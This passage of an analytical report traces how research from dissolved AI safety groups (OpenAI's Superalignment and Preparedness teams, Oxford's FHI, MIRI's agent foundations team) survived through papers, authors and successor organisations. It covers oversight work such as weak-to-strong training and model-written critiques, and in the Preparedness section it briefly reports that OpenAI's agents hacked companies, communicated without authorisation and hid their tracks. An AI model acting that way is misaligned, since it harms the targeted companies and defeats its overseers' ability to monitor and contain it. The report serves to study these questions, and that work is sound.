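The company could give outside researchers that access, but only if it were willing to trust them with its most valuable property. Otherwise, staff who moved to other teams may have access but be too busy for the old research, and those who left can't get in even though they have time for it.

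## The research of OpenAI's dissolved safety teams

Superalignment is the easiest of OpenAI's closed safety teams to trace, because its papers name its sub-teams and later author lists show who kept working on what. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's computing power, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. But Leike said the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" in its last months before closing, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). If a line of its research slowed after May 2024, the closure may not have been the cause.

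### Weak-to-strong generalisation

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with judgements that are sometimes wrong. Researchers who work on weak-to-strong generalisation study this problem with today's models by training a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measuring how far it outperforms the weaker one.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the method while the team was at full strength. They trained a small model on correct answers, used its error-prone answers to train a large one, and then trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

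PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. It did much worse at predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. Burns and colleagues warned that GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, so its abilities may be easier to draw out than those of a model that surpasses everything in its training data.

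The researchers released their code, and anyone can run the experiment with two public models. Outsiders had begun building on it by the month the team closed, when *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) appeared. A January 2026 survey of language-model theory, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), describes a body of work on when a student outperforms its teacher, and by how much. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues mathematically that this can't happen without pre-training. Noise prevents a model with no pre-training from finding a good solution, whereas a pre-trained model starts close enough to one to overcome its teacher's systematic errors. New training methods were still appearing in July 2026, including *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

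At least seven of the paper's 12 authors had left OpenAI by late August 2024. Two of them, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, resumed work on the problem at Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 paper they co-wrote with Wen, Qiu and others, describes using AI agents to work on it. Two human researchers first spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

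The comparison was uneven, because the agents worked a combined 800 hours, while two people working normal days for a week would manage little more than 100. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gain also did not carry over when Anthropic tried the method on a production model. Still, the agents did far better here than in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, where they had to decide for themselves what counted as a good result. Burns and colleagues had reduced their problem to a single score that a computer can calculate, which makes a line of research much easier for outsiders or machines to continue.

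The plan that Leike and Sutskever published in 2023, when they set up Superalignment, included handing alignment research to AI systems. In August 2026 Anthropic published a further study, co-written by Kirchner, that cites this plan. In it, agents looked for training methods to reduce ten common alignment failures. So at least part of Superalignment's programme seems to have moved to a competitor along with one of its leaders.

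### Sparse autoencoders

A language model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder learns to express that list as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these entries latents and hope each will represent a recognisable concept.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes training an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's internal activity. Latents commonly stop responding to anything, which happened to as many as 90% of them in the team's tests without countermeasures. The team reduced this to 7% in its largest autoencoder, but the autoencoder still failed to capture a good deal of GPT-4's activity. When the team replaced the real activity with the autoencoder's version, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model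 trained with a tenth of the computing power.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" came out on 6 June 2024, about three weeks after the Superalignment team's closure became public. The release included code and autoencoders for public models, but only a viewer for GPT-4. Outsiders could browse what the team had found in GPT-4 but couldn't extend the work without access to the model.

An appendix lists what each author did, information that is usually lost when a team closes. It records, for instance, that Tom Dupré la Tour made one discovery by refining an idea and some code from Carroll Wainwright, who isn't an author. Leo Gao's entry ends with "some early explorations into circuit sparsity". A circuit is the set of connections a model uses for a particular task.

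Seventeen months later, Gao, Bowen Baker and four others at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained new models with most connections set to zero, rather than trying to untangle a finished one. On simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. When they disabled only the parts in a circuit, the model did badly at the task, which showed that it had relied on them. They also trained "bridges" that translate between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one, which matters because the models people use are not sparse.

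It's a reasonable guess that Gao kept developing the idea after his team was dissolved, though one phrase in an appendix doesn't prove that the later paper grew out of Superalignment. Outsiders have since taken up the idea in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026). The first cites a forum post with a title suggesting that such circuits may be "interpretable yet unfaithful", meaning they could be easy to understand but still misdescribe what the model does.

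None of Gao's eight co-authors on the autoencoder paper worked on the 2025 paper, though Baker had worked on weak-to-strong generalisation. OpenAI therefore continued one researcher's line of research, but it's harder to say that it continued the group's.

Sparse autoencoder research never depended on OpenAI alone. Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million latents, though only 12 million were ever active, by the time Gao and colleagues published, and Google later released a large public collection for its Gemma 2 models. If everyone in Superalignment's interpretability group had quit research in May 2024, the field would still have had the method, but it would have lost some skilled people and the chance to study GPT-4.

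### Model-written critiques

Chatbot training depends on people rating answers, and raters miss more mistakes as the answers get harder to check. Superalignment's scalable oversight group trained models to point out those mistakes. OpenAI researchers had published a paper on the idea in 2022, before the team existed. William Saunders, who led that paper, later joined Superalignment and resigned three months before it closed.

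In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and compare critiques of it, then used the comparisons to train a critic, CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of the hidden bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a larger model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to do as well. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but a contractor working with it made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone and caught about as many real bugs.

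The paper appeared on 28 June 2024, with a note beside Leike's name that he had done the work while at OpenAI. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) followed in July and describes training models to solve school maths problems in a way that a judge can follow. Its acknowledgements include Jeff Wu and John Schulman, who had both left OpenAI by the end of August.

Most of the work in these summer papers must predate the closure, since data collection for CriticGPT alone had taken several months, so they don't prove that the research survived. They do show that OpenAI let people finish and publish, which codified knowledge that might have stayed in the company. A paper begun after May 2024, like the one on sparse models, is much better evidence that a line of research continued.

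No such paper from OpenAI on critiques has surfaced, but the work may have continued. CriticGPT used the company's own contractors, its ChatGPT training data and the same starting model as ChatGPT, so staff who moved to a product team could have kept building critics there without outsiders hearing of it.

Other groups have kept working on the topic. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) cited the CriticGPT paper within four months, and the references of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include 2025 papers on models that critique critiques and on a benchmark for oversight methods. This doesn't show whether any of these groups used what McAleese and colleagues had learnt or only cited them.

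### Where Superalignment's research stands

| Line of research | At OpenAI | Outside OpenAI | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Cannot be told | Continued elsewhere | Wen and colleagues, and a run of outside papers up to July 2026 |
| Sparse autoencoders and related interpretability | Continued, in a changed form | Continued elsewhere | *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and its outside follow-ups |
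| Model-written critiques | Cannot be told | Continued elsewhere, apparently by other people | 2025 papers on scalable oversight |
| Automated alignment research | Cannot be told | Continued elsewhere | Anthropic's 2026 studies |

The table lists no line of research as "stalled", partly because outsiders can't distinguish a line that stalled inside OpenAI from one that continued in secret. The table also covers only published research, so it would miss any promising project the team had that was a few months from its first paper in May 2024.

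### What a fall from 30 to 16 shows

Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16. He had left the company in April 2024, so he was counting from outside, though he still had friends there. He told Goldman that the departures were not coordinated and described people "individually giving up". If he was roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of its capacity for this research within months.

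The field lost much less. Leike and Schulman took safety research jobs at Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company to build safe superintelligent AI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Kirchner also went to Anthropic. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow a written specification, cites a 2025 Anthropic study co-written by Jonathan Uesato, who also left OpenAI. At least four of the ten leavers Goldman names therefore did safety research with Anthropic after leaving, though Schulman left for a start-up after about six months.

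A fall in headcount from 30 to 16 also doesn't show which researchers left. The papers on weak-to-strong generalisation, sparse autoencoders and CriticGPT have 22 authors between them, but only Leike, Sutskever, Wu and Gao worked on more than one. By the end of August 2024, only Gao was still at OpenAI. The company kept many of the specialists but lost three of the four people who had linked their projects.

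It also doesn't show what the remaining 16 were doing. Transformer found in May 2024 that only three of the ten main contributors to a Superalignment grants announcement were still at OpenAI. One of the three, Collin Burns, had left by the end of August. Another, Aleksander Mądry, was still at OpenAI but had been removed as head of Preparedness and now worked on AI reasoning. OpenAI said he would still do core safety work, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Whether he should count as having remained depends on how much of his time the safety work took.

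The estimate also leaves out later recruits. OpenAI hired Tomek Korbak, formerly of Anthropic; Mikita Balesni, from the evaluation group Apollo Research; and Jasmine Wang, from the UK's AI Security Institute. They brought different knowledge from what the people who left in 2024 had taken with them.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The work of these two teams is much harder to trace because research papers were not their main product. AGI Readiness advised OpenAI's executives and board, and Brundage said when he left that he had already told them a good deal about what the company needed to do. Such advice may be well informed, but outsiders can't cite it. A later adviser can use it only if someone kept it and still has the standing to raise it.

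The AGI Readiness team's economic researchers moved under OpenAI's chief economist, which probably kept their shared work intact, while the other members scattered. Miles Brundage left for independent policy research, where he could publish more freely, so his knowledge may have become more useful to the field. But much of the older policy group had already left before the closure. Of the roughly 29 OpenAI authors on four papers he co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, only five still worked there in October 2024.

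Mission Alignment doesn't seem to have published a distinct body of research. Outsiders can't tell whether the projects it took over from AGI Readiness were finished, dropped or passed to another team again.

### Preparedness and the whole picture

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the Preparedness team ended in July 2026, but neither disputes that its work is now divided by risk area. It is unclear whether a team still connects the work across those areas.

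Dylan Scandinaro's new job is some evidence for the Financial Times' version. OpenAI hired him from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead Preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that he has stayed at the company but now concentrates on AI that improves itself. If the person in charge of comparing all the risks now covers only one of them, the central team has at least shrunk. But Saachi Jain may have taken over the comparison, and OpenAI would then have a fair case that the team remains.

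Constantin's claim that no single team now holds the whole picture implies that one did before, which is doubtful. Mądry lost the leadership of the preparedness work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave it up the following spring to work on healthcare, and a company spokesperson said in April 2025 that several teams already shared the work. That month, a former employee complained of never being able to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it because safety procedures were so siloed. Scandinaro may have reunited the work in 2026, but he would have had only about six months.

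Someone still needs the overview. That summer OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) recounts. An expert on hacking might have relied on the sandbox to contain the agents, while an expert on containment might have assumed that they couldn't hack their way out. The danger came from the combination of the agents' skills and their containment, so assessing each separately could miss it.

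Jain is one person who could catch this, since the leaders of all the areas report to her. She became head of safety only in July, at first on an interim basis, and reports to a new vice-president for research and safety, Mia Glaese, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the reorganisation as giving safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He may be right, and knowledge is more useful before a decision than after it. But his argument is about influence, and a manager with influence still has to learn how the risks interact from people who now work separately.

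The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, could also provide the overview. In early 2025, OpenAI put the group, led by company veteran Sandhini Agarwal, in charge of safety governance. OpenAI said the group's leadership would rotate each year to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives".

Rotation may well help. After a few years, several people would know how to run the group, and it could survive any one of them resigning. But a leader who serves for a year leaves just as she has seen enough launches to compare them. Continuity then depends on former leaders and ordinary members staying. The 2025 version of OpenAI's risk framework describes the group's role without naming its members, so outsiders can't check whether the people who approved one model's safeguards were still there for the next. Even a stable committee preserves mostly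 the reasons for decisions. It may not know why the biology testers abandoned a particular test, which is the sort of thing a single testing team would remember.

### What reassignment keeps, and what outsiders can't see

Gao's career since 2024 is the best argument for reassignment. He stayed at OpenAI, kept access to its computing power and models, and within eighteen months had a new result that other people could use. Leike and Kirchner lost access to OpenAI's models when they left, and the method they had helped invent worked well elsewhere mainly because it doesn't need any particular model. A researcher whose work depends on one company's unreleased systems would do better to stay if the company lets her continue that work, as Kokotajlo said OpenAI did for some Superalignment staff.

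Reassignment didn't visibly preserve the reason for doing these projects side by side. Superalignment studied how to supervise models, how to look inside them and how their training generalises because its leaders thought they would need all three to control a system smarter than its makers. Each specialist can continue alone for years without asking whether the projects still fit together. The diversified companies in the disk-drive study also kept many of their staff after leaving the business, but outsiders still made less use of their patents.

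Outsiders can sometimes see more than what is in the published papers. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators with similar access could ask a reassigned researcher why her old team dropped an approach, if OpenAI consented and she felt free to answer.

Whether staff do feel free is now in dispute. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the start of October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal a month before. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, that the decision had nothing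 to do with raising concerns, and that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Nobody outside the company can judge the evidence, but even if OpenAI is right, cautious employees may now tell outsiders less.

Korbak had been investigating why the written reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI points to its published research on monitoring, and his colleagues may know everything he learnt. But if he had ruled out some explanations and told only one colleague, no author list or safety report would show it.

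## The research of the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI's agent foundations team

Several people in OpenAI's dissolved teams had worked with FHI first. Miles Brundage was first author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that grew out of an FHI workshop, and William Saunders co-wrote a 2017 paper on having a person block an AI system's dangerous mistakes while it learns. Sandberg's history of the institute cites both and includes a 2018 photograph of Jan Leike discussing AI safety in an FHI seminar room. FHI had been passing people and topics to other organisations for years, so when Oxford University closed it in April 2024, much of its knowledge was already elsewhere, some of it in teams that were about to close too.

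MIRI's agent foundations team was far smaller and worked on one subject. When it left MIRI two months later, it had no obvious place to go.

### FHI's slow closure

FHI had plenty of money when the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020. Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy had given the institute £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Sandberg says much of this stayed unspent because the faculty had little capacity to hire and then stopped hiring. By 2022 the institute's staff couldn't update their own website. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would let the remaining contracts run out.

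This was a miserable way to run an institute, but it gave people four years to find somewhere else to work. The Governance of AI Program, which Allan Dafoe had started in 2017, used that time best. It left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and is now the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). For the next three years, its researchers could still ask former colleagues at FHI questions, an advantage that researchers don't have after a sudden closure.

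FHI had also deliberately handed work to others long before the freeze. Its administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh became the founding executive director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012. A collaboration with another Oxford institute took over a project on whether insurers' shared mathematical models could cause them all to fail together.

The freeze probably harmed training most. FHI had often found job applicants too focused on narrow topics and too uninterested in connecting their research with other people's, so in 2018 it set up a Research Scholars Programme, which let promising young researchers spend two years at the institute. The programme needed new scholars every year, and FHI presumably couldn't take them on while it couldn't hire. Its senior researchers kept their skills but had fewer and fewer people to teach.

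### Where three of FHI's topics went

AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and agreements could steer the development of AI, no longer depends on FHI. GovAI is still known as an AI policy think tank in 2026. Tom Reed worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and then at GovAI before becoming a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, so people can now build careers by moving between organisations that barely existed when Dafoe arrived at Oxford.

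Even MIRI has a technical governance team, where Aaron Scher works on how countries could verify that others were keeping to an agreement on AI. FHI had studied a similar problem in 2021, when Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe drew lessons from the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. This doesn't show that Scher draws on their paper. He finished his first degree in 2022, moved into AI safety soon afterwards, and began alignment research in 2023 with MATS, a mentoring programme for new researchers. The field can evidently recruit and train people for this topic without FHI.

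The institute's work on estimating existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, has travelled mainly as published method. One of its best-known papers, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg, dealt with very small risks. An expert may show that an experiment is almost certainly safe, but the expert's argument could be wrong, so the full risk is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

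Suppose a safety review puts the risk from a particle accelerator at one in a billion. If the review's reasoning has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case is one in ten thousand, the total risk is about one in ten million. That is a hundred times the review's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is flawed.

Anyone can use this formula without having met the people who devised it. But they have to estimate how likely it is that an argument they find convincing is wrong, and the formula doesn't help with that. An experienced risk researcher may be much better at this than a newcomer, and may be unable to explain why.

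FHI's practice of surveying experts has also continued elsewhere. Katja Grace's 2017 survey found that AI researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave a non-trivial probability to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Grace and others repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Jan Brauner, whose pandemic research Sandberg counts among FHI's contributions, co-authored the 2023 survey. Both repeats came before FHI closed, so they are evidence of work that had already moved elsewhere.

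It is harder to tell who in 2026 compares AI with other threats to humanity. The Cambridge centre was founded with the same focus as FHI, but funding may be moving away from comparing risks. EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund. For now, the new fund will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI.

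In its broadest research, which it called macrostrategy, FHI asked how present actions might affect humanity's distant future and looked for considerations that would overturn a plan, such as the discovery that a map is upside down. Long-serving members produced the last of this work. Ord and Sandberg published on humanity's long-term trajectory and the lifespan of civilisations in 2023, and Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* came out just before the institute closed.

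Macrostrategy seems to depend on individuals far more than AI governance does. Sandberg led the Grand Futures programme, which studied the physical limits of what an advanced civilisation could achieve. When he wrote the final report, most of the programme's results were due to appear in a book he had not yet published, so much of its knowledge depended on him finishing the manuscript.

Bostrom and Ord's reputations should let them work on whatever they like, but a newcomer would have more trouble getting paid to do the same. EA Funds is only one funder, but it is one of the likelier ones for work on flourishing futures and digital sentience, two of FHI's later interests. It says it will consider such projects but expects them to be a small minority of its grants.

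### Whether FHI's approach went with its topics

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said in its closing statement that its former members would continue to research its questions, at Oxford and elsewhere. Some have, including Owain Evans, who led FHI's 2021 paper on AI systems that don't lie and still publishes research on language models. The broader claim that other institutions now pursue FHI's topics is convincing for AI governance, plausible for risk estimation and rather weak for macrostrategy.

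But FHI meant to hand its subjects on. Sandberg compares it to a greenhouse whose staff let each subject go and moved on to new seedlings. Organisations that took up a single subject have no particular reason to look for new ones. If closing FHI destroyed something, it was probably the ability to notice early that a subject mattered and to show sceptics that progress was possible.

Around 2010, FHI began to wind down its research on cognitive enhancement, even though academics and the public were still keen on it, because it seemed likely to matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. Sandberg's report gives this reason, so a future institute can learn from the decision. It would be much harder to learn from a report how to recognise when to leave a popular topic.

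Much of the rest depended on people being in the same building. Before the pandemic, Sandberg often failed to reach his office in the morning because colleagues drew him into research conversations on the way. FHI moved premises during the pandemic, when the staff couldn't all meet in person, and people were already leaving because of the freeze. The faculty's decision not to renew contracts didn't cause the loss of habits that had already gone by 2023.

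FHI may also not have been the only place with this ability. Sandberg says it was often not the only early organisation working on a topic, and that many of its outside associates did most of the work of building the new fields. Those people never worked at FHI, so they did not disperse when it closed. His anonymous colleague adds that FHI showed a university institute could do serious work on humanity's long-term future. Bostrom had to persuade funders of this in 2005, whereas anyone who tries now can point to FHI as an example.

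### Why MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an agent should reason and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about, can modify itself, and has to deal with other agents. Its researchers hope this theory will let people predict how a superintelligent system would behave in situations where nobody has tested it.

MIRI lost hope gradually. It started to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and kept the agent foundations team at the same size over the next two years. In a strategy update at the start of 2024, MIRI (2024) ranked policy and communications above research but said that its alignment research would continue. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) also said that the organisation was still supporting technical research. By the end of June, MIRI no longer had an agent foundations team.

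Lack of money didn't force this decision. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserves, which would cover its planned activities for just over two years.

Soares and Yudkowsky had concluded that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. On that view, most other alignment research was hopeless too, so MIRI's decision gives funders little reason to think that agent foundations was less promising than, say, interpretability.

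Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart wrote in the same strategy update that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more research to support regulation, and thought MIRI's experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for that purpose.

### Who left and who stayed

The closure reduced the team's research time before anyone left. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that the discussions leading to the closure, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. A little over a month after losing his job, he had no new funding. He had opened a Patreon page, where readers could pay him directly, and had mostly decided to stop worrying about money for a while so that he could think.

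Readers of the post pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest payment level to earn a salary. He added a $500 level, and someone promptly signed up. This was generous, but it's hard to plan several years of mathematical research around such gifts.

People inside and outside MIRI had told Demski to carry on with roughly the same research, and he intended to. He mainly studies when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep particular properties, such as the ones that make it safe. The agent can copy the properties, but its new version may be more intelligent, so the agent can't predict in detail what the new version will do and has to trust it on general principles. People would face the same problem when deciding whether to trust a very capable AI system.

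Leaving MIRI may have made Demski's research more useful to others. He said he felt burned out by highly secretive work, and he thought secrecy slowed research significantly because outsiders couldn't respond to it. He planned to write more in public and open some of his research calls to anyone who wanted to listen. His plans give some support to the idea that a closure can bring knowledge into the open, though they covered his future work and not what MIRI had already tried in private.

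Scott Garrabrant left at the same time. Sam Eisenstat, who also worked on the foundations of reasoning and agency at MIRI, seems to have stayed. A copy of MIRI's *Team* page from spring 2026 lists him and Benya Fallenstein, another long-standing theorist, under research, but not Demski or Garrabrant.

Staff pages are poor evidence by themselves. MIRI's still listed Garrabrant in December 2024, six months after the team left. But by 2026 MIRI had clearly updated the page, removing people who had left and adding newer staff, so Eisenstat was probably still listed because he still worked there. MIRI also continued to support some alignment research after 2024. It therefore closed the team but kept at least one person who understood the subject.

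### How the team came back together

In 2026 Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat became colleagues again when they joined a new agent foundations team at Resolution with Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says they will continue in the spirit of MIRI's team.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, another research group, set up Resolution, a nonprofit, to work on the alignment of superintelligence. Its founders doubt that AI companies' current experiments will give good grounds for confidence before a superintelligent system is trained. So they are backing a mix of theory and experiments, and investing heavily in AI tools to speed up both.

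This is about as close as the field has come to reversing a closure. The three researchers already knew each other's ideas, so they didn't have to spend a year learning whose objections to take seriously. They also had no equipment to rebuild, because agent foundations research needs no laboratory or unreleased model. They may have lost less than the survivors in the studies of inventors' deaths, since they could talk to each other throughout their two years apart.

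The research seems to have continued in the meantime. One of the team's first projects, on trust and legitimacy, is related to earlier work called *Understanding Trust* and seems to pursue the same question Demski was working on when he left MIRI. A second, on what concepts are, will build on a theory called *Condensation*, and a third looks for better foundations for game theory. Gillen doesn't date the earlier work, so his post is better evidence that the research continued than of how much the researchers got done between 2024 and 2026.

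Money was scarce during those two years. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, and in 2025 it received $79,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design*. That might pay one researcher for a year, but it couldn't replace a research team.

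Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant from the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose earlier gift to FHI had sat partly unspent at Oxford. The grant is nearly 29 times MIRI's expected total spending for 2024. Only part of it will go to agent foundations, but Resolution says it pays well above normal nonprofit and university salaries, which should make it easier to keep people in theoretical work.

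Few others seem to have taken up the subject. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor's account of supporting a programme for basic alignment research, mentions agent foundations among the kinds of research MATS supports. Newcomers are still arriving, such as Alfred Harwood, a physicist listed on the research group Dovetail's *Contributors* page, who became interested in agent foundations at a training camp in January 2024. We would need to look much more closely at what they have proved to know whether they are extending the MIRI team's work or starting again.

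### Whether MIRI's doubts explain the slowdown

If agent foundations progressed slowly after June 2024, the closure may not have been the cause. MIRI had stopped trying to expand the team years earlier, and its leaders thought the research would take too long to help. When the organisation that invented a research programme gives up on it, other funders have a reason not to support it. Demski and Garrabrant might have struggled to raise money even if MIRI had kept them on as an independent group within its legal and financial structure.

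Gillen largely shares the pessimism about time. He thinks that agent foundations, like most other AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he considers delaying it a higher priority. But he still sees value in "continuing to chip away" at what people would need to know. He and his colleagues therefore agree with MIRI about a good deal but have drawn a different practical conclusion. The team's two-year gap is easier to explain by the lack of an employer willing to pay for slow research than by its members losing faith in the work.

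Resolution's founders are also betting that theoretical work can move faster. They argue that it should benefit more from AI tools because proofs give researchers a better way to tell which directions of automated research are promising. If they are right, MIRI may have ended the team shortly before its work became much faster. Gillen calls automation "worth trying" but doesn't know how much it will help, and he had worried that Resolution might end up making AI systems more capable.

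A reader of MIRI's strategy update had offered a different argument against giving up. The reader estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, and the problem looked hopeless until Einstein dropped the assumption that light needed one. This example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because we remember Einstein and forget the people whose strange ideas led nowhere. Still, the failure of so few people is weak evidence that a problem is impossible.

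A two-year interruption is serious by MIRI's own forecasts. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, so two years would be more than a fifth of the remaining time. The researchers kept working during the interruption, but they spent part of it filling in grant applications.

The ideas the team had already published were less likely to be lost. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee said that, in their personal opinion, the team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. A colleague's praise isn't independent evidence, and an idea can become foundational to discussions without anyone using it to prove a new theorem. But the comment shows that respect for the team's work survived at MIRI after MIRI stopped funding it.

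FHI left behind many organisations, most of which study only part of what it studied. MIRI's team left one obvious successor, which has several of the same people and wants to do the same kind of research. The number of successors is therefore a poor measure of how much of a group's knowledge has survived, but a better guide to how safe that knowledge is. AI governance would survive if GovAI closed, because researchers at many other institutions work on it. If Resolution lost interest in agent foundations before its new team had trained anyone else, Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat would be looking for funding again, and the subject would depend on whether they found it.

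## How duplicated work and stalled research could be measured

Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat are colleagues again, but nobody knows how much further they would have got if MIRI had kept paying them. Nor does anyone know how much more FHI and OpenAI's teams would have done if they had stayed open. Author lists can show that research continued after a closure, but not how much the closure delayed it or how many outside researchers have since spent months repeating what the group already knew. To find out, someone would have to compare closed groups with similar groups that survived, and state beforehand which results would count against the view that closures destroy knowledge and which against the view that they redistribute it.

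### What each view predicts

| Measure | If closures mostly destroy knowledge | If closures mostly redistribute it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Later projects repeat the closed group's findings more often than those of surviving groups | Later projects repeat both about equally often |
| Stalled directions | Most of the group's open questions get little or no further work | Former members or other people take up most of them |
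| Citations | Outsiders' citations to the group's papers fall faster than citations to similar papers | They fall no faster |
| Time to resume | Long, because newcomers have to redo the early steps | Short, because whoever resumes starts near where the group stopped |

The view that closures destroy knowledge would look wrong if other researchers rarely repeated a closed group's work and if its open questions advanced as fast as those of surviving groups. The view that closures redistribute knowledge would look wrong if newcomers kept running into failures that a former member could easily have warned them about, especially if she had stayed in the field and nobody had asked her.

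None of these measures means much alone. A low rate of duplicated work can mean that the knowledge has spread or that everyone has abandoned the topic. Citations are the most ambiguous measure. They fall for an old paper when a former member publishes a better version of its method and readers cite that instead, even though people are still using what she knows. They could also rise because people cite the group's work as a tribute.

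### Finding work that repeats what a group knew

Patent examiners already look for duplicated work. If an application claims something already known, or obvious from an earlier patent, the examiner objects and names that patent. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, counted these objections to test whether inventors repeat less of each other's work when they can read about it sooner. Under a law that took effect in November 2000, the US patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, rather than when it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues compared patents filed just before and just after the change, checked the result in two other ways, and found that earlier publication reduced duplicated claims by 2.9 to 14.3%.

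This supports the idea that a group can save other people work by writing up its findings before it closes. But a patent examiner compares applications with public documents, and a closed group's failures are mostly not public, so only its former members could recognise that someone had repeated one.

Software is a poor substitute for human judges of duplicated research, even when the earlier work is public. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for similarities between existing research and 50 research documents written by language models. The experts concluded that 24% either paraphrased earlier work or borrowed heavily from it. Automated plagiarism detectors did badly at catching ideas that a language model had deliberately copied. However, experts told to look for overlap will probably find more of it, including some that isn't there. Judges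 should therefore get the same instructions for a closed group's topic as for a surviving group's.

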